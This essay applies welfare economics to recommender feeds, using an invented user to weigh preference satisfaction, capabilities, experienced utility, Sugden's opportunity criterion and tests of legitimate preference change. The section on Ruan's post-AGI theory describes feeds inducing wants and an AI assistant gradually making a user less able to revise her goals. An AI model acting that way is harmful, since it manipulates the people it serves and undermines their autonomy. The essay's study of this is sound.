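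Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that most research on recommenders lacks an explicit view of this kind. Researchers usually describe a recommender as estimating users' preferences to find items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this justifies recommenders by their effect on welfare and measures welfare by the satisfaction of preferences. Yet they argue that researchers have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and instead allude to economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. Kleinberg and colleagues are less open to this criticism than most, because they say which preferences they count and readers can dispute that decision.

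### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden dispute that kind of choice, although they write about behavioural economics in general, not feeds. They argue that economists who correct choices for error assume an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychologists can explain many of the distortions, but nobody has described a mental process that would give the inner agent its preferences.

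In one experiment, the median value of a coffee mug was $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money, and $7.12 among students who could sell a mug they already had. The usual explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than gains. This explains the gap, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, or how much someone free of error would value the mug.

A defender could answer that an error-free person would settle on one figure. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler judge people's decisions against those they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard on Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has all these powers but otherwise shares Joe's feelings.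 The SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still not know how to weigh enjoyment against health. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. If he must rank the two to be rational, he can make up a ranking, but that would hardly show that Joe already had it.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends correcting preferences in this way, has a partial reply. He takes a preference to be a judgment that one option is better, all things considered, so a cake's position is no reason to judge it better. But he does not claim that sound reasoning can rank every pair of options, and where it can't, there is no preference to recover. Bernheim adds that people can choose systematically without coherent objectives, for example by working through a checklist. In that case,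 a welfare standard that depends on finding their "true" preferences would have nothing to measure welfare by.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind, which resembles the considered side of Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mainly to help with problems that automatic thinking can't solve, so we have no reason to expect it to rank everything by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues can answer that they use the two sides only as a simplification and do not rely on this psychology, but then they need another reason to judge welfare by the considered side's preferences.

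This objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Infante and colleagues accept that people would rather pay less for identical electricity, and that choosing a needlessly expensive tariff is therefore a mistake. They also think a model with two sides may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit. If Ines sets an alarm for eleven every night, ignores it and complains about it every morning, the model describes a conflict that she reports herself. If she watches whatever is at the top of the feed, she may be more like Joe. For cases like his, Infante and colleagues allow economists to construct a consistent set of preferences for practical purposes. They call this regularisation, and ask only that economists not present the result as what the person wanted all along.

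### Consistent values with an arbitrary starting point

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether people have settled values for ordinary products. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. They asked each student whether she would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then asked for the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so students had a reason to answer truthfully. For four of the products, the average maximum prices were:

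| | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered roughly three times as much as those with low numbers, although the numbers were unrelated to the products. Yet around 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the other.

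The students might have known too little about the products, so for the next experiment Ariely and colleagues used something that people could experience in full before valuing it. They had 132 participants, mostly students, listen to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some first read that the experimenters would ask whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others read the same thing with 50 cents, and the rest saw no figure. Over nine rounds, with real payments, participants named the least they would accept for hearing the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. On average, those who saw 10 cents asked for 40 cents, those who saw 50 cents asked for 60, and those who saw no figure asked for 44. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a weaker one when they repeated the experiment for a 2014 paper.

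Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her number ends in 25. Her preferences don't determine whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle. If she says yes, she has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent, so her arbitrary first answer becomes a precedent for later ones. Someone who remembered all her choices and cared about consistency could satisfy the axioms of revealed preference from then on, even if she had no such preference before the first question.

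### Which preferences are firm

The students ranked the two wines the same way even when the prices they offered tripled, so these experiments do not show that every preference is arbitrary. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a middle position, which it attributes to most researchers, that people construct preferences when something is new to them. It examines how different kinds of experience make those preferences more stable. If Ines has cooked for twenty years, her choice between two cooking lessons probably expresses a preference she already had.

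The rates at which people trade one kind of good for another, such as wine for money, seem much less stable. Welfare economists need these rates to express a gain in euros, and Kleinberg and colleagues need one, W, to compare the value of a video with the value of Ines's time. The evening on which she wanted five videos and watched nine was worth 6 if W is 1, but −3 if W is 2. If an irrelevant number can move W from 1 to 2, nothing about Ines determines whether the evening was worth her time.

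In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of even whether an experience was good or bad, despite sampling it.

### When the feed supplies the starting point

Suppose Ines has no opinion about boxing in January. One evening her feed happens to open with a knockout, and she watches it and then more boxing clips. By June she reliably prefers fights to cooking lessons. Economists who look for the preference behind her January choice may find only that she was willing to try either.

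Economists can recover what Ines prefers in June by correcting her choices for autoplay and for false beliefs about crime in her street. But they can't use this preference as an independent check on the feed, since the feed helped to create it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat users as static and leave such adaptation to future work. Suppose a fight clip was worth 0.5 to Ines's considered side in January and is worth 3 in June, with W = 1 throughout. Under their model, an evening of fights was not worth opening the app for in January, while an evening of five clips in June is worth 10. The model offers no way to judge whether this change was good for her.

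Waiting for her choices to settle would not solve the problem. Beshears and colleagues list "asymptotic choice", the choices people arrive at after long experience, as one of six sources of evidence about normative preferences. These choices are good evidence when experience corrects errors, as it does with late fees. But if the feed had opened with a cooking lesson that evening, Ines might have settled just as firmly on cooking.

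Some of her preferences would probably have been the same in either case. She would want to be awake at work, and she would not want anyone to deceive her about her street. She would prefer a well-filmed fight to a blurred one and a clear lesson to a muddled one. Economists can appeal to these preferences if the feed keeps her up until two or frightens her with false stories. To identify them, economists would have to compare her with people on other feeds, as they would to measure the feed's influence. Even then, these preferences may not be enough to rank a life with more boxing against one with more cooking.

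## The case for judging welfare by well-being or capability

Many philosophers would not use Ines's preferences to rank the lives open to her, because they think that satisfying a preference is not what makes a life go well. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people want some things as a means to something else and others because of false beliefs. A person can therefore get what she prefers and be worse off.

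Kreitner describes two rival families of theory. According to mental state theories, a life goes well if it feels good to the person living it. According to objective list theories, it goes well if she has what she should have, such as knowledge, long life or the ability to govern herself, whether or not she wants it. Either kind of theory would give Ines a standard that doesn't automatically shift when her tastes do.

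### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them too green to eat. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016) uses the fable against utilitarianism, the view that a society should satisfy people's wants as far as it can. If someone barred the fox from the grapes, a utilitarian would see no loss, since the fox doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of desire can hardly justify keeping them from him.

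Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The term "deprivation-adapted" distinguishes them from the status-quo-favouring tastes that von Weizsäcker also calls adaptive. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster means an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. A Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less does not have adaptive preferences in this sense, and may be rational.

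The fable can be read in two ways. The fox may falsely believe that ripe grapes are sour, in which case an economist can correct for his mistake. Or he may know the grapes are sweet but have lost his taste for sweet things. No information will bring that taste back, so only the second reading is a problem for judging welfare by informed preferences.

If the feed stopped offering Ines cooking lessons because fights kept her watching longer, she might, like the second fox, no longer miss them by June. The company could then delete every lesson and, judged by her June preferences, she would be no worse off.

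### Wanting less

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people with far less than Ines. Sen observed that people who have been poor or dominated for a long time often limit their desires to what seems feasible. He cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India.

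In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years. She earned less than the men, had no prospect of promotion, and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum also met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in a village without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

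These cases support an argument against measuring welfare by satisfaction. If a woman wants ten things and has four of them, giving her the other six would raise the share of her wants that are satisfied from 40% to 100%, but so would getting her to stop wanting those six. If satisfaction were the measure, both would benefit her equally, and a government should choose whichever was cheaper. Hardly anyone accepts that, so satisfaction cannot be the measure.

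Economists can reply that they compare two situations by a single ranking rather than counting satisfied wants. By the woman's original ranking, she gained nothing when she gave up hope. This reply is fair, but economists then need a reason to use her original ranking, and a woman deprived since birth may never have had a more demanding one.

Jayamma may not have adapted her preferences at all. She may have wanted better work all along and seen no point in asking for it. Her choices would then show only that carrying bricks was the best job open to her, and a preference theorist could agree that a better job would make her better off. Offering her one would test this. The argument therefore depends on people who would turn the better job down, and there may be fewer of them than the literature suggests.

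### What a person is able to do and be

Sen's alternative is the capability approach. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as reading, being well nourished or taking part in village life. Her capability is the set of combinations of functionings she could achieve. In Sen's notation, x stands for her goods, c(x) for what those goods offer, and f for the way she turns this into a life:

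b = f(c(x))

Here b is one combination of functionings. Her capability set contains every b she could reach with the goods she can obtain and the ways she can use them. Two people with identical bicycles have the same x, but their capabilities differ if one cannot ride. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but their capabilities differ because only the first could have eaten.

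The formula for capability does not include desires, so nobody can raise her capability just by wanting less. Nussbaum goes further than Sen by listing ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and play.

On this approach, a change of taste is neither good nor bad in itself. If Ines could cook, sleep and concentrate as well in June as in January, her new liking for boxing hasn't made her worse off. If months of short clips have left her unable to follow a half-hour lesson, her capability has shrunk, even if she doesn't mind. If she had instead learned to understand the boxing, her capability would have grown. But boxing and cooking can both count as play, and the list doesn't rank them, so the approach often can't settle the question that preferences left open.

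The formula is also hard to apply when Ines's habits make it difficult for her to do what she intends. Nothing external stops her from closing the app at eleven, but she rarely manages it. Whether an early night belongs to her capability set depends on whether f accounts for her self-control, which the formula doesn't specify.

### The sum of moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived an older standard, Jeremy Bentham's balance of pleasure and pain. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguish decision utility, which economists infer from choices, from experienced utility, which is how an experience feels while it lasts. If u(t) is how good or bad a person feels at moment t, the total for an episode is the sum over all its moments:

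U = ∫ u(t) dt

People do not always choose the option with the greater total well-being. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. They apparently judged each trial by how they remembered it, and the longer one had ended less painfully.

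Experienced utility provides a way to compare Ines's evenings even though her tastes have changed. In an invented example, an hour of cooking lessons in January scores 3 points a minute, or 180 in total. An hour of fights in June scores 4 points a minute, or 240, but leaves her irritable for two hours the next day, which subtracts 1 point a minute and reduces the total to 120. By this measure, the June evening is worse by 60 points, even if she prefers it.

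This verdict is clearer than the one based on either her preferences or her capabilities. But the measure shares a weakness with preference satisfaction, since wanting less can raise both. If a widow's low expectations really make her feel content, her total is high however little she has.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman still uses preferences to judge welfare, but only as evidence. As *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* explains, he proposes that a person's getting what she preferred can indicate that she is doing well, whichever theory of welfare one holds. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* likewise distinguishes theories on which satisfying a preference constitutes welfare from accounts on which it only provides evidence of welfare.

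A preference is good evidence under three conditions:

- The person is choosing for her own benefit.
- She is well informed about the options.
- She is a good judge of what benefits her.

A doctor relies on a patient's report of pain for similar reasons, without thinking that the report is the pain.

A feed probably weakens the condition of self-interest least, since people seldom scroll out of duty. It might still make Ines feel that she owes a favourite presenter her attention, or make her want to see a rival humiliated even if that harms her. It can do more harm by misinforming her, through misleading thumbnails or false stories about her street. But it could also inform her better than any shop could, for example by showing her how long she is likely to watch and how people like her felt the next morning.

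Her judgment is the hardest condition to assess. With varied experience and prompt feedback, she could become a better judge of what suits her. A narrow menu makes her a worse judge because she has less to compare. A feed that changes her tastes also changes the standard she judges by, so her preference may reflect what the feed supplied rather than what is good for her.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before we know which Ines prefers, fights and cooking are equally likely to be better for her, and that without the feed's influence she would prefer the better one 80% of the time. If she prefers fights, there is then an 80% chance that they are better for her. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the feed has made her prefer fights whether or not they are better for her. She would prefer them with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if they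 were better for her, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if they were worse. If she prefers fights, the chance that they are better for her is now only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If she prefers cooking despite the feed's influence, the chance that cooking is better for her is still 80%. The feed has weakened only the evidence from preferences it encourages. An economist who knew which preferences those were could still trust many of her other choices.

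Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being, or the best evidence in some other sense. Producing a reliability figure like the 80% would require a separate measure of well-being to check preferences against. Hausman hopes to stay neutral between theories of welfare, but this is difficult because checking preferences against pleasure may give a different result from checking them against capability.

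### The charge of paternalism

If welfare is not what people prefer, someone else may claim to know better what is good for them. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that her list of capabilities conflicts with many preferences women have about their own lives. Her main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them, so a woman who is able to take a job may still stay at home. But Nussbaum admits that the idea of choice behind her list is itself normative and gives critical reasoning a larger role than it has in many actual lives.

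Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational, and that the test is how the person herself appraises the preference. For example, a runner who takes up chess after an injury may be glad that she has come to love it. But appraisals can adapt too, so someone who has learned from poverty to expect little may also approve of expecting little.

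In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences as those of deprived people that perpetuate their deprivation. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that she thinks these preferences are a problem because they do not lead to a flourishing life, not because the people who hold them lack autonomy. She treats these people as agents making reasonable choices among poor options, and objects to accounts, including Nussbaum's, that in her view portray women as victims of backward cultures. For example, a woman might reasonably choose to eat last because she will depend on her sons in old age, and a pension would help her more than being told to be independent.

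Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what flourishing involves, and deliberative because outsiders have to work with the people concerned before trying to change anything. This is a good answer to the complaint that critics of adapted preferences look down on the people who have them, but a weaker answer to the complaint that critics overrule those people, since a woman may hear all the arguments and keep her preference. For Ines, the approach gives a reason to discuss her lost sleep with her but little reason to question her taste for boxing, however she acquired it.

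### Reports of happiness adapt too

Asking people how they feel may not avoid the dispute about who knows best, because their answers can shift just as preferences do. Bernheim notes that someone rating her happiness from 1 to 7 may use 4 for whatever is typical. If Ines answers 4 in January and again in June, her evenings may be as good as before, or she may have changed what she counts as typical, and even ideal data cannot show which without further assumptions.

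Bernheim's example is colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Most people expect it would make them extremely unhappy, but patients report being about as happy as everyone else. Yet they are often willing to pay large sums to have it reversed. Bernheim infers that they have probably adjusted the scale they use to rate their happiness, and perhaps dislike admitting sadness. Or they might feel as well as they report but want the reversal for other reasons, such as dignity or convenience. Either way, their ratings leave out something they care about.

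In pilot surveys, Bernheim and Jim Andreoni found that people were reluctant to admit sadness. Very few people rated their current happiness below 4, although such ratings were common for times in the past. One group also predicted how happy they would say they were after a bad event, while another group, drawn at random from the same population, predicted how happy they would feel. The first group's predictions were higher.

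Bernheim's deeper reason for preferring choices to survey answers is that the two have different purposes. When Norma chooses for herself, she weighs the different sides of her experience to pick what benefits her most. An economist advising a government on her behalf has the same aim, and so can use her weighing. When she answers a survey, she is deciding which words fit. At a party, she might say that wine would make her happier than soda, but choose soda because she has to drive home.

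Even a perfect record of a person's feelings, giving u(t) for every moment, would not show how she weighs one moment against another. Kahneman's sum of u(t) gives every moment equal weight. Bernheim would use reports of well-being only to predict choices, for example to work out where people would live if they understood how a long commute feels.

The argument from purpose is persuasive when Norma's tastes are settled. It helps less with Ines, who chose for her own benefit in both January and June but reached opposite conclusions. Self-reports can't settle that disagreement either, but they can show a possible problem that choices don't. If each month she watched more and rated her evenings lower, someone should find out why, as researchers try to do when they measure well-being alongside use.

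### The argument applied to advanced AI

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies the capability argument to an economy in which AI systems can do much of the valuable mental work. Ruan defines value as what an intervention adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible baseline and taking account of who benefits and of social and planetary limits. Ruan also proposes that revealed preferences become a less valid guide to welfare when AI shapes preferences. A platform could become very good at satisfying wants it had induced or intensified, and an AI assistant could pursue someone's stated goal while gradually making her less able to revise it.

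Ruan concludes that engagement should never be the only measure of welfare for an adaptive system. The more power a system has over people's preferences, the more evidence Ruan asks for, including independent measures of well-being and signs that people endorse their preferences on reflection. Ruan also sets minimum standards, such as freedom from manipulation and a real possibility of leaving, and holds that other benefits cannot make up for failing to meet them.

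Most of this argument is old, though its setting is new, and Ruan credits Sen and Nussbaum with the underlying insight. But they wrote about people who had learned to want too little, whereas a feed may lead people to want more of what it sells, as Galbraith complained advertising did. Requiring more evidence as influence grows is useful, but this requirement already follows from Hausman's account. In the calculation above, Ines's preference would be weaker evidence if the feed were more likely to have fixed it.

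The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much any system changes what people want. It also gives no test for separating an induced preference from a learned one. It would need such a test to answer Hayek, who thought people learn nearly all their wants from others. Ruan's criteria of information, reflection and the freedom to revise would rule out some of Ines's choices, but not a taste for boxing that she understands, endorses and could give up.

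Ruan replies to the charge of paternalism that preference satisfaction isn't neutral either, because it favours the institutions that have already shaped people's choices. On this view, the alternative to open value judgments is hidden ones under private control. This is a good reason to make a company disclose what its feed is designed to achieve, but a much weaker reason for a government to substitute its own aim, since an official who openly states what is good for Ines can still be wrong.

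## The case for judging opportunities and how preferences form

An official who does not know what is good for Ines could still try to give her more options. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden proposed judging economic systems roughly by the opportunities they give people, so that people's wishes count even if their preferences are incoherent. Other writers judge how a person came to have her preferences and, like Sugden, do not begin by ranking boxing against cooking.

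### More to choose from

Let O be the set of options from which Ines can choose. For one person, the idea is:

If O′ contains everything in O and something more, then O′ serves her interests better.

The extra option must be one she might have a reason to take, which rules out the same video at a higher price.

In a whole economy, what one person can have depends on what others choose, so Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, uses a different rule. He calls the list of everyone's option sets a regime. A trade is dominated for someone if her set already lets her have the same goods and more money. A regime satisfies the Opportunity Criterion if it meets two conditions:

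1. The trades that people choose from their sets balance, so that whatever one person acquires, others give up.
2. In any balanced combination of trades that the regime does not allow, at least one person's trade is dominated.

Suppose Ines has 10 euros, and her friend Tomas has 10 euros and a boxing ticket. If a rule forbids them to trade, Ines can't buy the ticket for 4 euros. That sale is dominated for neither of them, and both might want it, so the rule fails the second condition. Now suppose they can trade at 4 euros, and she chooses to buy and he chooses to sell. A sale at 6 euros would be dominated for Ines, who can buy the ticket for 4, and a sale at 3 would be dominated for Tomas, who can sell it for 4, so the new regime satisfies the criterion.

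This reasoning assumes only that people value money. It holds even if Ines prefers the match to a concert on Monday and the concert to the match on Tuesday. Sugden also defines a stronger criterion, which applies the second condition to every group of people as well as to everyone together. He proves that every competitive equilibrium satisfies it and that, in the limit as an economy grows by replication, only competitive equilibria do. Older theorems about satisfying preferences are similar, but they assume coherent preferences.

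### Why the criterion needs no underlying preference

Suppose for a moment that Ines does have a ranking, and let U_θ(x) be the score that her tastes θ give to option x. Then for every possible θ:

the highest U_θ in O′ ≥ the highest U_θ in O

This is true because every option in O is also in O′. An official can therefore offer her the larger set without knowing whether she will want fights or lessons next month.

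Sugden does not rely on her having any such ranking. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, he says that each person has an interest in being able to act on whatever preferences she has when she chooses. He pictures a continuing person who regards her future preferences as her own, even if she would now like them to be different. In January, Ines could value having both lessons and fights available in June without knowing which she will watch.

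The inequality above uses the same tastes on both sides. If a larger catalogue changes Ines's tastes, the two scores come from different rankings and she can't compare them. Sugden's continuing person doesn't need to compare them, because she accepts whichever tastes she turns out to have. By the same reasoning, a feed that changes Ines's tastes doesn't violate the criterion as long as it takes no options away.

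Schubert objected that people sometimes want fewer options. Ines might want a lock that closes the app at eleven, but a competitive market that sold her the lock would also sell her a way to bypass it. Sugden accepts that some people want binding limits, for example on addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them. He considers these cases exceptional, but they may be less so on phones. Brown (2025) reports in *Recommended Selves* that 78% of participants in an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to.

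Many real changes add some options and remove others. If the app gains a thousand fights and loses ten lessons, neither the old catalogue nor the new one contains the other, so the simple rule for one person can't rank them. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden extends a version of his criterion to compare how much opportunity different economic regimes provide.

### Thoma's criticism

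Sugden argues for ranking sets of options instead of the options themselves, drawing on his critique of the inner rational agent. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of that critique but denies that it justifies such a drastic step.

She begins with a dilemma for economists who look for a preference behind people's choices. If this preference is an actual state of mind, every inconsistent choice must come from weakness of will, which is implausible. If it is what the person would prefer under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with the actual person. For example, someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to keep books from someone who is curious.

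Thoma proposes basing welfare on direct desires, which are people's attitudes to features of their options, such as taste, health or cost. People form preferences by weighing these desires, often at the moment of choice. Suppose Ines wants both excitement and learning, but has never settled how much each matters. In one frame she picks a fight clip, and in another a history documentary. Thoma would treat both choices as permissible ways of weighing her desires, and conclude that neither video is definitely better for her. But if Ines picks the documentary over an advert in every frame, the documentary probably serves her desires better. This gives Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation a justification that doesn't depend on a hidden ranking.

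Thoma's approach also lets an economist recommend the documentary when the app has room for only one of the two. Sugden's rule implies only that a menu with both is better than a menu with just one.

Thoma acknowledges that her approach has a weakness because it allows economists to overrule mistaken choices of means. She asks why we should defer to people who may be wrong about what is ultimately good for them, but not when they are wrong about how to get it. Her argument shows only that Sugden's critique is not enough to establish his criterion, not that the criterion is wrong. If a feed changes Ines's direct desires, Thoma's method, like Bernheim and Rangel's, can't show whether the change was good for her.

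### The same catalogue, with less of it in view

A feed can change what Ines considers without removing any of her options. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, cited by Brown, describe how recommenders cut a catalogue of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user, and then rank those. On many apps, the user can still find the others by searching.

In an invented example, Ines uses an app with six kinds of video, and she can search for any of them. Out of every 30 evenings, she would most enjoy fights on 9, cooking on 8, history on 5, music on 4, repairs on 3 and travel on 1. These tastes never change. In January the home screen shows all six kinds, but at the end of each month the app takes the kind she watched least off the screen. She never thinks of searching, and if the kind she would most enjoy is missing from the screen, she watches a fight.

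| | Kinds she can search for | Kinds on the home screen | Evenings spent on fights | Evenings with the kind she would most enjoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| February | 6 | 5 | 10 | 29 |
| March | 6 | 4 | 13 | 26 |
| April | 6 | 3 | 17 | 22 |
| May | 6 | 2 | 22 | 17 |
| June | 6 | 1 | 30 | 9 |

By June she watches fights every evening, although she would have enjoyed something else more on 21 of the 30 evenings. She has the same options as in January, so she has lost nothing under Sugden's rule. If the company had added gardening videos in May and never shown them to her, she would even have gained under the rule.

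Sugden could reply that Ines is free to search, and that a responsible person is accountable for not searching. He could also count effort as part of an option. A documentary on the home screen and the same documentary after two minutes of searching would then be different options, and the second would be worse in the way a more expensive ticket is worse. On this reading, Ines has lost five good options by June, and the loss counts under the rule.

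Counting effort works if Ines considers searching and decides it is too much trouble, but not if she has stopped thinking of history altogether, because then the two minutes are not what prevents her from watching it. An economist would have to study her attention to detect that loss, but much of the criterion's appeal was that it required no theory of how people decide.

Some economists have criticised the criterion on related grounds. Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, argue that it largely neglects context and the abilities people need to navigate a set of options. *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* follows Sen in arguing that people care about the process of choosing as well as the options. Sugden answers that his approach puts opportunity before welfare and before people's perceptions of their own agency. But he had argued in *Opportunity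 as Mutual Advantage* (2010) that measures based on the contents of a person's option set miss open-ended aspects of opportunity.

### How a preference came about

In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on AI alignment, Nora Ammann asks whether a change in someone's values came about legitimately, which she separates from whether the new values are good. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love it. In another, Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so if only Elsa's change is objectionable, the reason must lie in the process. Ammann thinks the important difference is how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

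A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system suggests many videos about it. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley was more passive than Daniel, and the company had aims of its own, but the process was far less coercive than the cult's.

Ammann adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes either. The shrinking home screen leaves Ines's tastes unchanged, but it may keep her from coming to love travel films.

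*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to look at how preferences form. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure, so revealed preference can't distinguish the two. The paper calls for models of value that would separate a change in preferences that people would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation, but acknowledges that work on them is still mostly theoretical.

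Together, these discussions suggest four tests of how a person acquired a preference:

- Endorsement: she would approve of the process if she understood it.
- Reasons: the process showed her something that counts in favour of what she came to like.
- Control: she could resist the change or reverse it.
- Fair dealing: the process did not serve someone else at her expense.

Brown's account of authenticity bears mainly on the endorsement test. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he argues that people are authentic when they act on desires they want to have. Feeds make this harder because they learn from behaviour that doesn't reveal which desires people want to have. Someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may like it, hate it, think it a waste of time, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking.

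Brown thinks authenticity also requires self-understanding, which a feed can help or hinder. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. But Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative women. Farah concludes that she is behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives, though the recommender may only have responded to where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions. Without an explanation, the endorsement test is hard to apply, since even the engineers rarely know which patterns a recommender has found.

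### A teacher, a campaign and a feed

Suppose Ines's parents send her to a piano teacher when she is eight. The teacher drills her in scales, praises her, and shows her how the melodies in a Bach fugue answer each other. By twelve she loves Bach, and as an adult she is grateful. The lessons pass the endorsement test. They partly pass the reasons test, because the fugue gave her something to admire, but praise and repetition also did much to shape her taste. They fail the control test, since at eight she could not refuse. They pass the test of fair dealing, because the teacher earned the fee by doing her good.

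Next, a company fills the city with films of confident runners, and Ines pays 120 euros for its shoes when an equally good pair costs 80. She knows how advertising works and has no strong opinion about it, so the endorsement test gives no clear result. The campaign fails the reasons test because the runners' confidence is no evidence that the shoes are good. It passes the control test because she can look away and her liking for the shoes fades when the films stop. It fails the test of fair dealing because she overpays by 40 euros, unless we count the prestige she enjoys as a benefit, as Stigler and Becker would.

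Finally, a feed trained to maximise watch time gives Ines a taste for boxing. (Real feeds usually have mixed aims. In a simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces, a likely share counts ten times as much as a likely "like", and likely clickbait counts against a post.) She would probably object if she learned that the software picked each clip because people like her had found it hard to stop watching. Some clips do explain the boxers' footwork, which is a reason to enjoy the sport, but the software would have shown her anything else that held her attention equally well. She can close the app, but the software keeps learning what stops her from closing it, and clearing her history would not remove the taste. The company profits from her hours, and whether she is worse off depends on what she would otherwise have done with them.

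| | Piano teacher | Shoe campaign | Watch-time feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Passes | Unclear | Probably fails |
| Reasons | Partly passes | Fails | Partly passes |
| Control | Fails | Passes | Partly passes |
| Fair dealing | Passes | Fails | Depends on what she gives up |

The control test alone implies that the shoe campaign is more legitimate than the piano lessons, and few people would accept that. The endorsement test has a different weakness, because people may judge a process by the tastes it gave them. Even if Elsa learned exactly how the cult had shaped her tastes, she might be glad that it had. The control test handles her case better.

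Unlike the other tests, the test of fair dealing requires us to know what is good for Ines, because we have to judge whether the feed profits at her expense. Passing all four tests wouldn't show that a preference is good for the person who holds it. A climber might come to love dangerous mountains freely, for good reasons and with nobody profiting from it, and still die young. A failed test is better treated as a reason to give the resulting choices less weight as evidence, as Hausman's account does with a preference that the feed encouraged, than as proof that the person is worse off.

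### Does any upbringing pass?

Small children cannot understand or refuse most of what their parents do to them. They acquire a first language, a sense of humour and a liking for certain food before anyone can give them reasons. Parents also raise children partly for the parents' own benefit, to have company or to pass on a faith. If failing one test makes a preference illegitimate, almost all preferences are illegitimate, including those people would use to decide whether they endorse their upbringing. Hayek made a similar argument against Galbraith about learned wants.

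One reply is that legitimacy comes in degrees, which Ammann leaves open. A strict but loving home may then be less legitimate than a freer one but far more legitimate than Elsa's cult. The difficulty is weighing the tests against each other, because the weights can change which process ranks higher. Suppose a process gets 1 for a pass, ½ for a partial or unclear result and 0 for a fail. The piano lessons score 2½ and the shoe campaign 1½. If control counts three times as much as each of the other tests, the lessons still score 2½, but the campaign scores 3½.

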